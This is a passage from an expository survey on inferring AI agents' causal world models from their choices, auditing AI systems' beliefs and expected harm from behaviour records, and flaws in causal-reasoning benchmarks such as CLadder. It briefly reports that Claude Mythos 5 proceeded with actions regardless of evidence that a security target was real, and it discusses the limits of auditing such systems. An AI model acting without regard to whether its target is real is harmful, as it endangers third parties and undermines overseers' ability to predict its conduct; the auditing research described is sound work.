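The proof extracts a causal model from the agent's choices. Levine explains this with a choice between two treatments, illustrated here with invented numbers. The agent's score is the share of patients it cures. Treatment B cures 30% of all patients. Treatment A works only on patients of a certain hidden type, and we want to know what share of them the agent expects it to cure.

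We vary the share of patients who have the type, tell the agent the share each time, and note which treatment it picks. If nobody has the type, it picks B. As the share rises, A becomes more likely to work, and the agent switches to A at 50%, where it must be treating the two as equally good. If A cures a fraction *p* of patients with the type, then 0.5 × *p* = 0.30, so *p* = 0.60.

The general method mixes two interventions. One is the intervention we want to learn about, which applies with probability *q*. The other is a comparison case in which we already know the payoffs, and it applies with probability 1 − *q*. If the agent switches from B to A at *q*\*, the gain from choosing A in the first case must balance the loss from choosing it in the second:

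*q*\* × gain = (1 − *q*\*) × loss

In the example, everyone has the type in the first case and nobody has it in the second. A cures nobody in the second case, so choosing it there loses 0.30. Because *q*\* = 0.5, the gain in the first case must also be 0.30, which again gives A a cure rate of 0.60.

An agent with some regret may switch at slightly the wrong point. If A really does cure 60% of patients with the type, the error could be this large:

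| Largest regret allowed | Share at which the agent might switch | Cure rate we would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 48.3% to 51.7% | 58.1% to 62.1% |
| 0.03 | 45% to 55% | 54.5% to 66.7% |

Tripling the regret roughly triples the error, as the theorem leads us to expect.

We can find causal arrows by repeating the procedure. Suppose an infection might cause the hidden type, and doesn't otherwise affect how well the treatments work. In a simulation, we infect some fraction of the patients, make sure that none of the others has the type, and raise the fraction until the agent switches to A. If it switches at 62.5%, A must cure 48% of infected patients, because 0.625 × 0.48 = 0.30. Since A cures 60% of patients with the type, 80% of infected patients must have it. If a similar comparison implies that only 20% of uninfected patients have the type, then the infection causes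 it. We learn this from the agent's choice of treatment alone, without observing the type in anyone.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, and a simulated agent that chose between two actions. Whenever the worse action fell within the permitted regret, the agent chose at random. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the normal gap in expected score between the two actions, the method found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

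These environments are tiny, and the theorem assumes that we can consult the agent's exact policy as often as we like. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments we would need if each showed only a single action.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The method works only if we know what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent that switches at 50% might care only about cures and put A's cure rate at 60%. Or it might put the rate at 75% and consider A's side effects as bad as losing 7.5 cures per 100 patients, since 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.075 is also 0.30. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, we can never separate an agent's goals from its model of the world using its behaviour alone.

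The agent's decision must also not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. For example, choosing a treatment does not change who has the hidden type, and labelling an X-ray does not change the patient. The theorem therefore covers classification and prediction, but not most robots and other systems that act over many steps. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these systems, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

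At least one change in the environment must alter which decision is best. If treatment A were best for every possible patient, an agent could always choose it without knowing anything about the patient.

Telling the agent which intervention is in force makes the theorem stronger. Coping with an unannounced change is harder than coping with an announced one, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

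The qualifier "almost all" excludes environments in which effects cancel out. For example, *X* might change how widely *Y* varies but not its average, while only the average matters to the agent's score. The best decision would then never depend on *X*, and we could not detect *X*'s effect on *Y* from the agent's choices. Such a coincidence has probability zero if we draw the environment at random from a smooth distribution. But engineered systems are not drawn at random, and one designed to hold some quantity steady may contain cancellations on purpose.

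The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with every local intervention on every relevant variable, including variables it never observes. No real system is guaranteed to do this. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still yield some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not establish how much.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose a network learns to diagnose a disease from records of symptoms. Enough records will show how often the disease and each symptom occur together, but passive records generally don't show which causes which. When they don't, no training method can use those records alone to make the network robust to changes in both the disease and the symptoms. It would also need further assumptions or data from changed conditions.

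### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a companion result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees which state it is in, and each action has fixed probabilities of leading from one state to another. The paper defines a world model as any good enough approximation of these probabilities.

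Instead of facing changes in the environment, the agent faces many goals, each made up of as many as *n* sub-goals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences. Its failure rate is δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the policy of such an agent, an observer can estimate any transition probability *p* with an error of at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

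Suppose a transition has a probability of 0.5 and an agent is half as likely to succeed as an optimal agent. If the agent meets that standard on goals with 201 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent that is a tenth as likely to succeed as an optimal agent, if it meets that standard on goals with 1,001 sub-goals. So even an unreliable agent must have learned a great deal about its environment if it can pursue goals with many sub-goals. The bound is less informative about rare transitions, where a small absolute error can be many times the true probability.

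The method again finds the point at which the system's choice changes. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. We ask a robot to pull the lever 100 times and to choose beforehand whether to aim for at most *k* openings or more than *k*. A capable robot picks the more likely outcome, so the value of *k* at which its choice changes shows roughly how often the lever works.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the formal bound guaranteed nothing. But the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle longer goals. They also prove that the result requires goals with more than one step. An agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next state even if its policy contains no information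 about the transition probabilities.

This theorem guarantees less causal knowledge in an agent than the 2024 one. Suppose each state records whether a room is smoky and whether an alarm is ringing. The transition probabilities show what is likely to follow each action, which is all an agent needs to plan well. But if the smoke and the ringing start within the same step, the probabilities generally don't show which caused the other. An agent could therefore achieve every goal in this environment and still not know what would happen if someone disconnected the alarm. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

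### What a task forces an agent to know

Both theorems assume that the agent never does too badly, whatever the intervention or goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average, and allows for agents that act partly at random or see only part of their situation. Nayebi calls the paper's results "selection theorems" because they show which internal structure good performance selects for.

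The proofs turn prediction into betting. Suppose some event follows an action with probability 0.8. Betting on the event wins 80% of the time, and betting against it wins 20%. If an agent makes the wrong bet in a fraction *w* of cases, its win rate falls by 0.6*w* from a possible 0.8, which is a relative regret of 0.75*w*. An agent with a relative regret of 3% therefore makes the right bet 96% of the time.

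Such bets show only whether the agent treats an event as more likely than not. It would bet the same way whether it gave the event a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. To find the probability the agent assigns, Nayebi has it choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance until the agent switches.

An agent that cannot see its whole situation also needs memory. Suppose two patients look identical today, but one took a drug last week that reverses the likely effect of the next dose, so the right bets for the two patients are opposite. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the patients will bet the same way on both, and will often be wrong about one.

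To perform well, an agent only has to make the distinctions that its tasks test. If nobody scores a diagnostic system on cases where a drug the patient took last week matters, the system can do well without remembering that drug. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a high score that a system has learned a causal fact, unless getting that fact wrong would have lowered the score.

Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of what each action would lead to does not generally determine what would have happened to a particular individual under a different action, unless the results involve no chance. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover such counterfactuals either. This matters for judgments of harm because an agent could always choose the treatments that maximize survival, and its choices would still not show how many of the patients who died after a treatment would otherwise have lived.

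### Good predictions, wrong causes

None of these theorems applies to a system that does well only in familiar conditions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light reliably shows whether the driver is braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the network brakes.

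De Haan and colleagues produced this failure deliberately in several simulated control tasks and video games by giving networks their previous action as an input. In the game Pong, knowing the previous action made a network better at predicting an expert's moves in recordings it had not trained on, but worse at playing. They also cite an earlier driving-game experiment that compared a network given the car's recent path with one that was not. The network with the path was better at predicting driving it had not trained on, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when the networks drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

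An ordinary test on held-out recordings cannot catch this mistake, because the light and the braking occur together in those recordings too. Setting the light by hand would catch it, since the human driver would ignore the light and the network would not. De Haan and colleagues' remedy relies on interventions of this kind. They train a policy for each hypothesis about which observations matter to the expert, then choose among the policies by trying them out or by asking the expert about situations where the policies choose different actions. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting the expert's actions correctly when someone intervenes on the observations requires the right causal graph, a forerunner of the later theorems.

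More recently, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then asked whether it had learned Newton's mechanics or only the shapes of orbits, which the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described before Newton explained them.

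The test, called an inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from a small amount of new data. Unlike most methods called probes, it does not read the network's activations. The experimenter first specifies the facts that should matter, which for orbits are the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on those facts, train the network a little on each, and examine its answers to new cases. If the network has learned to rely on those facts, it should give related answers when the facts are similar and distinguish cases where they differ.

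The orbit network did poorly across 100 invented tasks, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. All were physically meaningless, and three had no distance term. The program found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

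The force test was partly unfair because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the orbits contained little information about one of the two masses in the law. But a network that lacked only this information should still have predicted a force that weakened with the square of the distance, and this one did not.

An experiment with the board game Othello gave a similar result. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict moves, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. They then trained the networks on new tasks that depended only on the position of the pieces. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. The same network without the Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. In the other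 kinds of network, the Othello training improved the first score but lowered the second.

The networks seem to have grouped together boards that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a position with exactly the right legal moves. This is consistent with the earlier finding that editing an Othello network's representation of the board changes its predicted moves, because a network can use board information to find legal moves without relying on the whole board when it learns another task.

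### Why the findings are compatible

The orbit network did not meet the theorems' conditions, because it was trained on undisturbed planets and forecast only undisturbed orbits. It did not have to predict where a planet would go if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, or if a passing star pulled the planet off course. Kepler's ellipses predict undisturbed orbits very well but help little with predicting the effects of such disturbances. A system that predicted the results of all such disturbances would need the information in Newton's law, but a network can forecast ordinary orbits without it.

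The studies also define "world model" differently. Richens and colleagues count anything that predicts the next state accurately enough for each action as a world model. The orbit network nearly meets that standard, although its task involved no actions. Vafa and colleagues set a much stronger standard, requiring the network to build on the same underlying facts when it learns a new task.

The theorems also don't show that a robust agent contains anything resembling a causal graph. An agent that used an enormous table listing the best decision for every possible intervention would have no regret, and we could extract a causal model from it by finding where the best decision switches. Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether an agent uses the extracted model to plan. To find out whether a network represents causal variables and uses them, researchers have to read and edit its internal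 states.

Another difficulty for an audit is that the theorems assume a competent agent, so the model they recover is approximately true of the agent's environment. An auditor usually wants to know what the system assumes, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can recover this too, if we assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model rather than those of the real world.

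Suppose treatment A really cures 75% of patients with the hidden type. The agent should then switch to A when 40% of patients have the type. If it switches at 50%, it is acting as if the cure rate were 60%, and the auditor has found a specific error. But this method works only if the agent's choices respond consistently to what it learns about its situation. Over most of the range that Anthropic tested, stronger evidence of a real target barely changed how often Claude Mythos 5 went ahead. An auditor can't infer a belief from behaviour like that because it has no clear switching point.

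## How much of a system's causal model can be inferred from watching it?

To extract a causal model from a system's choices, an auditor has to change the system's surroundings at will and see how the choices respond. Auditors of working systems often can't do this. A hospital that uses an AI to choose treatments may have only a record of what the AI chose for each patient and how the patient fared, all under ordinary conditions. Bellot and colleagues found that such a record usually narrows the possible causal models behind the AI's decisions to a range, and sometimes doesn't narrow them at all.

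### What the auditor sees and what the auditor assumes

The record contains the information the AI had about each case, its decision and the outcome. For the record to be complete, the AI must have tried every option in every kind of case at least occasionally, for instance while exploring during training. The auditor has all the information that the AI's choice depended on, so comparing treatments among similar patients works like a randomised trial. The auditor therefore knows what follows from each decision under ordinary conditions.

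The auditor then makes three assumptions. First, the AI picks the decision with the highest expected score according to its own structural causal model. Second, the auditor knows what that score is. Third, the AI is grounded, meaning that the effects it expects from each decision match the real ones in the environment where the auditor watched it. Grounding is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment.

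Any structural causal model that reproduces the record of the AI's behavior could be the AI's model. The auditor can be sure of a claim about the AI's beliefs only if the claim holds in all of these models. Where the models differ, the auditor can report the highest and lowest values they give.

The calculations use the outcomes of the decisions but not which decision the AI preferred. Someone with a good clinical trial of the same treatments could compute the same ranges without seeing the AI. The ranges apply to the AI's beliefs only under the assumption of grounding, so an auditor has to check that assumption separately.

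### Two models with the same record

In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease. Blood pressure, *Z*, also affects the result, and *Z* is 1 when it is high. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways the auditor cannot observe. In the table, 1 means the treatment works and 0 means it fails. Models A and B predict the same results when blood pressure takes its usual value, but different results under do(*Z* = 1).

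| Patient type | Usual *Z* | Treatment 0, usual *Z* | Treatment 1, usual *Z* | Model A: treatment 0, do(*Z* = 1) | Model A: treatment 1, do(*Z* = 1) | Model B: treatment 0, do(*Z* = 1) | Model B: treatment 1, do(*Z* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
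| Success rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models produce the same record. Among patients with high blood pressure, treatment 0 works for half and treatment 1 works for all. Among the others, each treatment works for a third of patients.

Suppose the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets *Z* to 1. If the AI has model A, it expects treatment 1 to succeed in 80% of cases and treatment 0 in 20%, so it will choose treatment 1. If it has model B, it expects treatment 1 to succeed in 40% of cases and treatment 0 in 80%, so it will choose treatment 0. More records from ordinary patients would not help the auditor predict which treatment the AI will choose.

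The record does help with types 1 and 4. Their blood pressure is already high, so setting it to high changes nothing, and the two models have to agree about them. Types 2, 3 and 5 never have high blood pressure in the record, so a model can assume anything about how they would respond if they did.

### Ruling out a decision

We can find the range by counting. Out of 100 patients, 40 have high blood pressure anyway. Treatment 1 works for all 40, and we don't know whether it would work for the other 60 if *Z* were set to 1, so it would work for between 40 and 100 patients. Treatment 0 works for 20 of the 40, so it would work for between 20 and 80. At worst, treatment 1 works for 40 fewer patients than treatment 0 (40 against 80), and treatment 0 works for 80 fewer than treatment 1 (20 against 100). Bellot and colleagues report these differences as −0.4 and −0.8. Either treatment might be worse,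 so the auditor cannot rule out either choice.

In general, write P*d* for probabilities when the decision is *d*. The auditor can rule out a decision *d*\* under do(*Z* = *z*) exactly when some other decision *d* satisfies

P*d*(*Y* = 1, *Z* = *z*) > P*d*\*(*Y* = 1, *Z* = *z*) + 1 − P*d*\*(*Z* = *z*).

The left side is the lowest success rate that *d* could have, and the right side is the highest that *d*\* could have. If no decision *d* satisfies the inequality, some model that fits the record makes *d*\* at least as good as every alternative. When the AI sees part of the patient's situation before deciding, a rescaled version of the inequality applies to each situation. Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable if the auditor can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains.

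Suppose instead that 90 of 100 patients have high blood pressure, and that treatment 1 works for 80 of those 90 and treatment 0 for 40. With *Z* set to 1, treatment 1 would work for at least 80 patients and treatment 0 for at most 50, so a grounded AI would not choose treatment 0.

If the decision doesn't affect *Z*, the test can succeed only when more than half of the recorded cases already have the value in question. The conditions that matter for safety are often rare, so the test often can't succeed for them. When a condition never occurs in the record, one decision's advantage over another under that condition could be anything from −1 to 1. A long record of security exercises with only simulated targets would therefore put no limit on what a model might expect to happen when the target is real.

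### Evidence that narrows the range

Records from several environments can narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose a hospital plans to fix both blood pressure and heart rate, and only 20% of its past patients happened to have both at the planned values. The plan's effect on the other 80% is unknown. At another hospital, a drug already fixes blood pressure at the planned value, and half the patients also have the planned heart rate. If the AI is grounded at both hospitals, the unknown share falls to 50%. Bellot and colleagues prove that records from an environment where someone has already made part of the planned change never give a wider range than ordinary records alone.

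The range also depends on how precisely the AI knows what will change. If we tell it only that something different determines blood pressure at a new hospital, it could interpret this in any way, so the range is again −1 to 1, whatever the record contains. The range narrows a little if the AI also learns how common high blood pressure is there. If 90% of the new patients have it, up from 40%, treatment 1's advantage among those patients is at least about −0.56, but there is still no useful limit on how much worse treatment 0 might be. The formula gives conservative bounds, so the true range may be narrower.

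Knowing the causal graph can be far more informative. Suppose the auditor knows that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. The outcomes of patients with naturally high blood pressure then show what would happen if everyone's were high, so treatment 1 would succeed in 100% of cases and treatment 0 in 50%. The auditor can therefore predict that the AI will choose treatment 1.

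But this assumption is false in both model A and model B, where the patient's type affects both blood pressure and the outcome. An auditor can't detect the mistake from the record, because a model with no hidden common cause would fit it equally well. The assumption must also hold in the AI's own model, not just in the world. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the AI about the causal structure so that it can update its model. They also consider a milder assumption, that no hidden factor remains once we compare patients who share some measured characteristic. This still leaves a range, but a narrower one than the record alone gives.

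### Imperfect competence and unknown goals

Relaxing the assumptions about the AI widens the range. Suppose the AI's probability estimate for any event can be off by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues sampled random distributions within this tolerance and found worst cases of −0.55 for treatment 1 and −0.88 for treatment 0, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 before. These figures are slightly above the exact limits of −0.6 and −0.9 because sampling rarely finds the most extreme distribution. If the AI also ignores small differences in expected score, the auditor can rule out a decision only when an alternative beats it by more than the largest difference the AI ignores.

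An auditor can infer even less when the agent's goal is unknown, because an auditor who sees only behaviour cannot separate what the agent wants from what it believes. In the medical example, the AI might have learned an idea of a healthy patient that only partly matches the hospital's medical test. If the auditor knows nothing about how the two are related, the range is −1 to 1.

Suppose the auditor knows that the AI would count at least 90% of the hospital's successes as successes. Among patients with high blood pressure, the AI would then count at least 36 of treatment 1's 40 successes. But it might also count some of treatment 0's failures as successes, so by its standards treatment 0 might succeed for all 100 patients when *Z* is set to 1. Treatment 1 could therefore be worse by 0.64, and by a similar calculation treatment 0 could be worse by 0.82. Even if the AI counted all of the hospital's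 successes, the worst case for treatment 1 would be −0.6 rather than −0.4. To predict the AI's choices, an auditor also needs to know which outcomes it counts as failures.

Some systems may not maximise an expected score. For example, a developer might train an AI never to take an action that meets some description of harm, however high it scores. Predictions that leave out this rule could be wrong.

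### Does the system expect its decisions to be fair?

An auditor may also want to know whether an AI expects its decisions to be unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues treat these as questions about the AI's causal model, and an auditor can learn much more about expected harm than about expected unfairness from the record of the AI's behavior.

Their main definition of fairness is counterfactual. It compares how well people in one group did under a decision with how well they would have done under the same decision if they had belonged to another group. The fairness gap is the second figure minus the first, and the decision is fair if the gap is zero. Suppose a decision works out well for 70% of a group. The record shows the 70%, but it contains nobody who changed groups, so the hypothetical figure could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the gap anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

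This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an auditor who has only the record can never conclude that an AI expects its decision to be unfair, or that it expects the decision to be even approximately fair.

A different definition, direct discrimination, is based on what would happen if we set everybody's group while holding their other characteristics fixed. This concerns interventions rather than what would have happened to particular people, and the record puts some limits on its value. But those limits always include zero too, because a hidden factor associated with both group and outcome could account for any difference in the record.

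### Does the system expect to do harm?

For harm, Bellot and colleagues use the counterfactual definition from Richens and colleagues. When outcomes are simply success or failure, the expected harm of an action is the share of people for whom it fails but a baseline action would have succeeded. Let *a* be the success rate of the baseline and *b* the success rate of the chosen action. We can derive the limits on harm by dividing people into four groups:

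| | Chosen action works | Chosen action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline works | *s* | *h* (harmed) |
| Baseline fails | *g* (benefited) | *n* |

The success rates are *a* = *s* + *h* and *b* = *s* + *g*. Subtracting gives *h* = *a* − *b* + *g*, so *h* is at least *a* − *b*, and it can't be negative. It also can't exceed *a*, the share for whom the baseline works, or 1 − *b*, the share for whom the chosen action fails. Therefore

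max(0, *a* − *b*) ≤ harm ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *b*).

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give an equivalent formula and show that no one could improve it without further assumptions.

The theorem printed by Bellot and colleagues instead gives the limits max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*), which are the limits on *s*, the share for whom both actions work. It therefore gives a harm of 1 when both actions always work and nobody is harmed, and a harm of 0 when the baseline always works, the chosen action always fails and everybody is harmed. Their proof correctly defines harm as the probability that the baseline works and the chosen action fails, but the formula uses the chosen action's success rate instead of its failure rate. The version in the conference proceedings has the same error. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the correct formula also limits harm to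 a range that is never wider than 0.5.

In the medical example, with treatment 0 as the baseline, *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6, so the harm of treatment 1 is between 0 and 0.4. (The printed theorem happens to give the same range here, because the two success rates add to 1.) Taking blood pressure into account narrows the range. Treatment 1 always works for patients with high blood pressure, so it harms none of them. Among the other 60% of patients, each treatment works for a third, so treatment 1 harms at most a third of them, or 0.2 of all patients.

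Models A and B both put the harm at 0.2, because treatment 1 fails for type 3 and treatment 0 would have worked. But we can pair the outcomes differently and get the same record:

| Patients with normal blood pressure | Models A and B | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 | Only treatment 1 works | Neither works |
| Type 3 | Only treatment 0 works | Both work |
| Type 5 | Neither works | Neither works |
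| Harm of treatment 1, as a share of all patients | 0.2 | 0 |

In the alternative model, treatment 1 harms nobody. Under ordinary conditions, an AI that simply maximises success would choose treatment 1 with either model, so an auditor watching it could not tell whether the AI's model implied that treatment 1 harms a fifth of patients or none.

Switching the patients with normal blood pressure from treatment 0 to treatment 1 has no average effect, yet it might harm a third of them. *What's the Harm?* (2022) makes this point and derives the tightest possible limits on the share of people a change harms, using everything known about them beforehand, just as we used blood pressure.

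A further causal assumption can determine the harm exactly. If treatment 1 never fails where treatment 0 would have worked, its harm is 0. If the chosen action never works where the baseline would have failed, the harm is exactly *a* − *b*. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity. Applying monotonicity to an AI's perceived harm again means assuming that the AI believes it holds.

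Assigning responsibility in a single case requires a related figure, the probability that a person for whom the chosen action failed would have done well under the baseline. In the medical example, treatment 1 fails for 40% of patients and harms between 0% and 20%, so treatment 0 would have worked for between none and half of the patients for whom treatment 1 failed. The limits can be more informative. If the baseline fails for 10% of people and the chosen action for 30%, at least two thirds of the failures would not have happened under the baseline. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often found an exposure responsible for an injury when it more than doubled the risk. If no hidden factor distorts the comparison, doubling the risk guarantees that the exposure was necessary for at least half of the injuries among those exposed, so courts that use this rule are cautious about assigning responsibility.

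### How many observations would an auditor need?

All of these ranges assume that the auditor has an unlimited record and so knows every probability exactly, which Bellot and colleagues list as a limitation. With 100 patients per treatment, a measured success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the limits on harm are uncertain too. Dividing patients by blood pressure narrows the limits but leaves fewer patients in each group. *What's the Harm?* offers statistical methods that give cautious but valid limits even when the estimates for particular groups are poor.

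Sampling is also a problem for an auditor who can intervene, because Richens and Everitt's extraction method needs the agent's exact policy. Levine poses an open problem about an environment with a known causal structure of yes-or-no variables and a known score for the agent, whose regret never exceeds δ under any local intervention. Each experiment shows one action drawn from the agent's policy. The problem is to find how many experiments it takes to recover the causal graph and every probability in the model to within η, and how that number depends on δ.

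Only the mathematician posing the problem knows the "known causal structure", so the auditor still has to infer it. Levine suggests starting with environments that have only two variables, where one can work out exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour and then measure how much sampling degrades the extraction method.

More data reduces the error in measuring an agent's behavior, but not the error in inferring its beliefs from that behavior. If an agent always chooses the better treatment, ten well-chosen experiments can locate its switching point to within 0.1 percentage points, because each experiment halves the interval that contains it. But an agent with some regret may switch early or late, or choose at random when the treatments are nearly equal. Repeating the experiments would show precisely how that agent behaves, but not exactly where it thinks the treatments are equally good.

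*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem about agents with many goals to agents that act partly at random and to environments they only partly observe. An observer can still construct a model of the environment from a randomised agent's policy, but it will be less accurate than one constructed from a deterministic agent's policy.

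An auditor can also ask a language model directly which treatment would be best if everyone's blood pressure were high. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because a system's answers may not match its behavior.

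## Do tests built on interventions and counterfactuals measure causal reasoning or familiar wording?

A language model can answer a causal question correctly without causal reasoning. If it answers that smoking raises the risk of cancer, it may have calculated this from figures in the question, or it may be repeating a claim that appears thousands of times in its training text. To tell these apart, researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, with answers that follow from a stated causal model.

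### How CLadder makes a question

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, in 2023. Its yes-or-no questions cover all three of Pearl's levels and are written by a program. The program picks a type of question, a small causal graph and a set of probabilities, then calculates the answer. It uses templates to turn the problem into a short story that describes the graph, lists some of the probabilities and asks a question.

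Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, reprint a CLadder question about patients who may or may not take the drugs that their doctors assign:

| | No treatment assigned | Treatment assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Take all the assigned drugs | 18% | 59% |
| Have freckles | 30% | 29% |

Will taking the drugs increase the chance of freckles? Hidden factors might influence both who takes the drugs and who has freckles, so comparing takers with non-takers could mislead. But those factors don't influence the assignment, and the assignment can affect freckles only through the drugs. It raises drug-taking by 41 percentage points and changes freckles by −1 point. If the drugs have the same average effect on everyone, that effect is

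(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.024.

Taking the drugs lowers the chance of freckles by about 2.4 points, so the correct answer is "no".

Other questions are much easier. In one, an alarm rings for 42% of people who do not drink coffee and 66% of those who do. The question is whether drinking coffee increases the chance of the alarm ringing, and comparing the two numbers gives the right answer.

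### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62% of CLadder questions correctly and the first LLaMA model 44%, while guessing would give about 50%. Those figures are now out of date. Clarke, Karn and colleagues reported results on 9,866 newly generated questions in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026). They tested some models both with and without reasoning, meaning the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers.

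| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 75.6% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on CLadder's published questions that use invented words and 95.2% on those whose stories contradict common sense. It therefore did not need familiar words or plausible stories to score well, although it may have seen the questions in training.

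Newer models do well on harder tests too. *CausalDS* (2026) gives causal tasks to AI agents that analyse data. GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1% in one ranking and 90.4% in another, compared with 81.0% and 69.0% for GPT-5.5.

### Faults in the generated questions

Clarke and colleagues doubt that a high CLadder score shows causal reasoning, because many of its questions can be answered with a shortcut. A model can answer most questions about the average effect of an intervention by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. In the freckles question, those probabilities are 30% and 29%, so the shortcut gives the correct answer, "no".

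It fails on a similar question that Yu and Zhou reprint, which asks whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. Low cholesterol rises from 71% without the treatment to 76% with it, so the shortcut gives "yes". But the share of patients with a sister falls from 48% to 8%, so the estimated effect is 0.05 / −0.40, or −0.125, and the correct answer is "no". (The story is absurd, but the arithmetic is the same.)

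To test how far shortcuts could go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, a few of its probabilities, and whether it contained phrases like "more likely". The random forest answered 87% of questions correctly, more than any of the GPT models did without reasoning. The researchers also trained four language models with publicly available weights, which had previously scored between 52% and 64%. All four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 example questions and 94% after 16,000. CLadder questions have been public since 2023, so commercial models may have had similar training.

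The generator's code shows why this works. In the part of CLadder meant to be easy, causes change their effects in consistent directions, so a model that recognises the story can often guess the answer. In some graphs, *X* and *Y* both affect a third variable and have no other connection, so *X* has no effect on *Y* whatever the probabilities are, and a question about that effect always has the same answer.

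CLadder's questions about collider bias have a worse fault. Collider bias is a misleading correlation that appears when we look only at cases selected by a common effect. For example, if either talent or good looks can make people famous, the two may be negatively correlated among famous people even though neither affects the other. CLadder's questions include such a correlation, but the recorded answer doesn't depend on it. The answer is always "no" when the question asks whether *X* affects *Y*, and always "yes" when it asks whether *X* does not affect *Y*.

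This fault makes a model look better than it is if the model has learned the pattern, but it can also make a careful model look worse. The questions ask what the correlation means, and a careful reader could answer that it doesn't mean either that *X* affects *Y* or that *X* has no effect. Answering "no" to both wordings would score 50% if they were equally common. Seven of the nine GPT models that Clarke and colleagues tested without reasoning scored between 50% and 57% on these questions, perhaps partly because of this ambiguity.

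Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a solver should need. Removing the background and the description of the graph lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were not reasoning causally in the first place.

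That conclusion is too strong. A solver who knows the subject can often reconstruct a missing graph from the story and which probabilities the question supplies. Without the numbers, the solver can use general knowledge, which is more accurate than random guessing when the stories are realistic. The deletions only show how well models guess when information is missing, so they don't show how models answer the complete questions.

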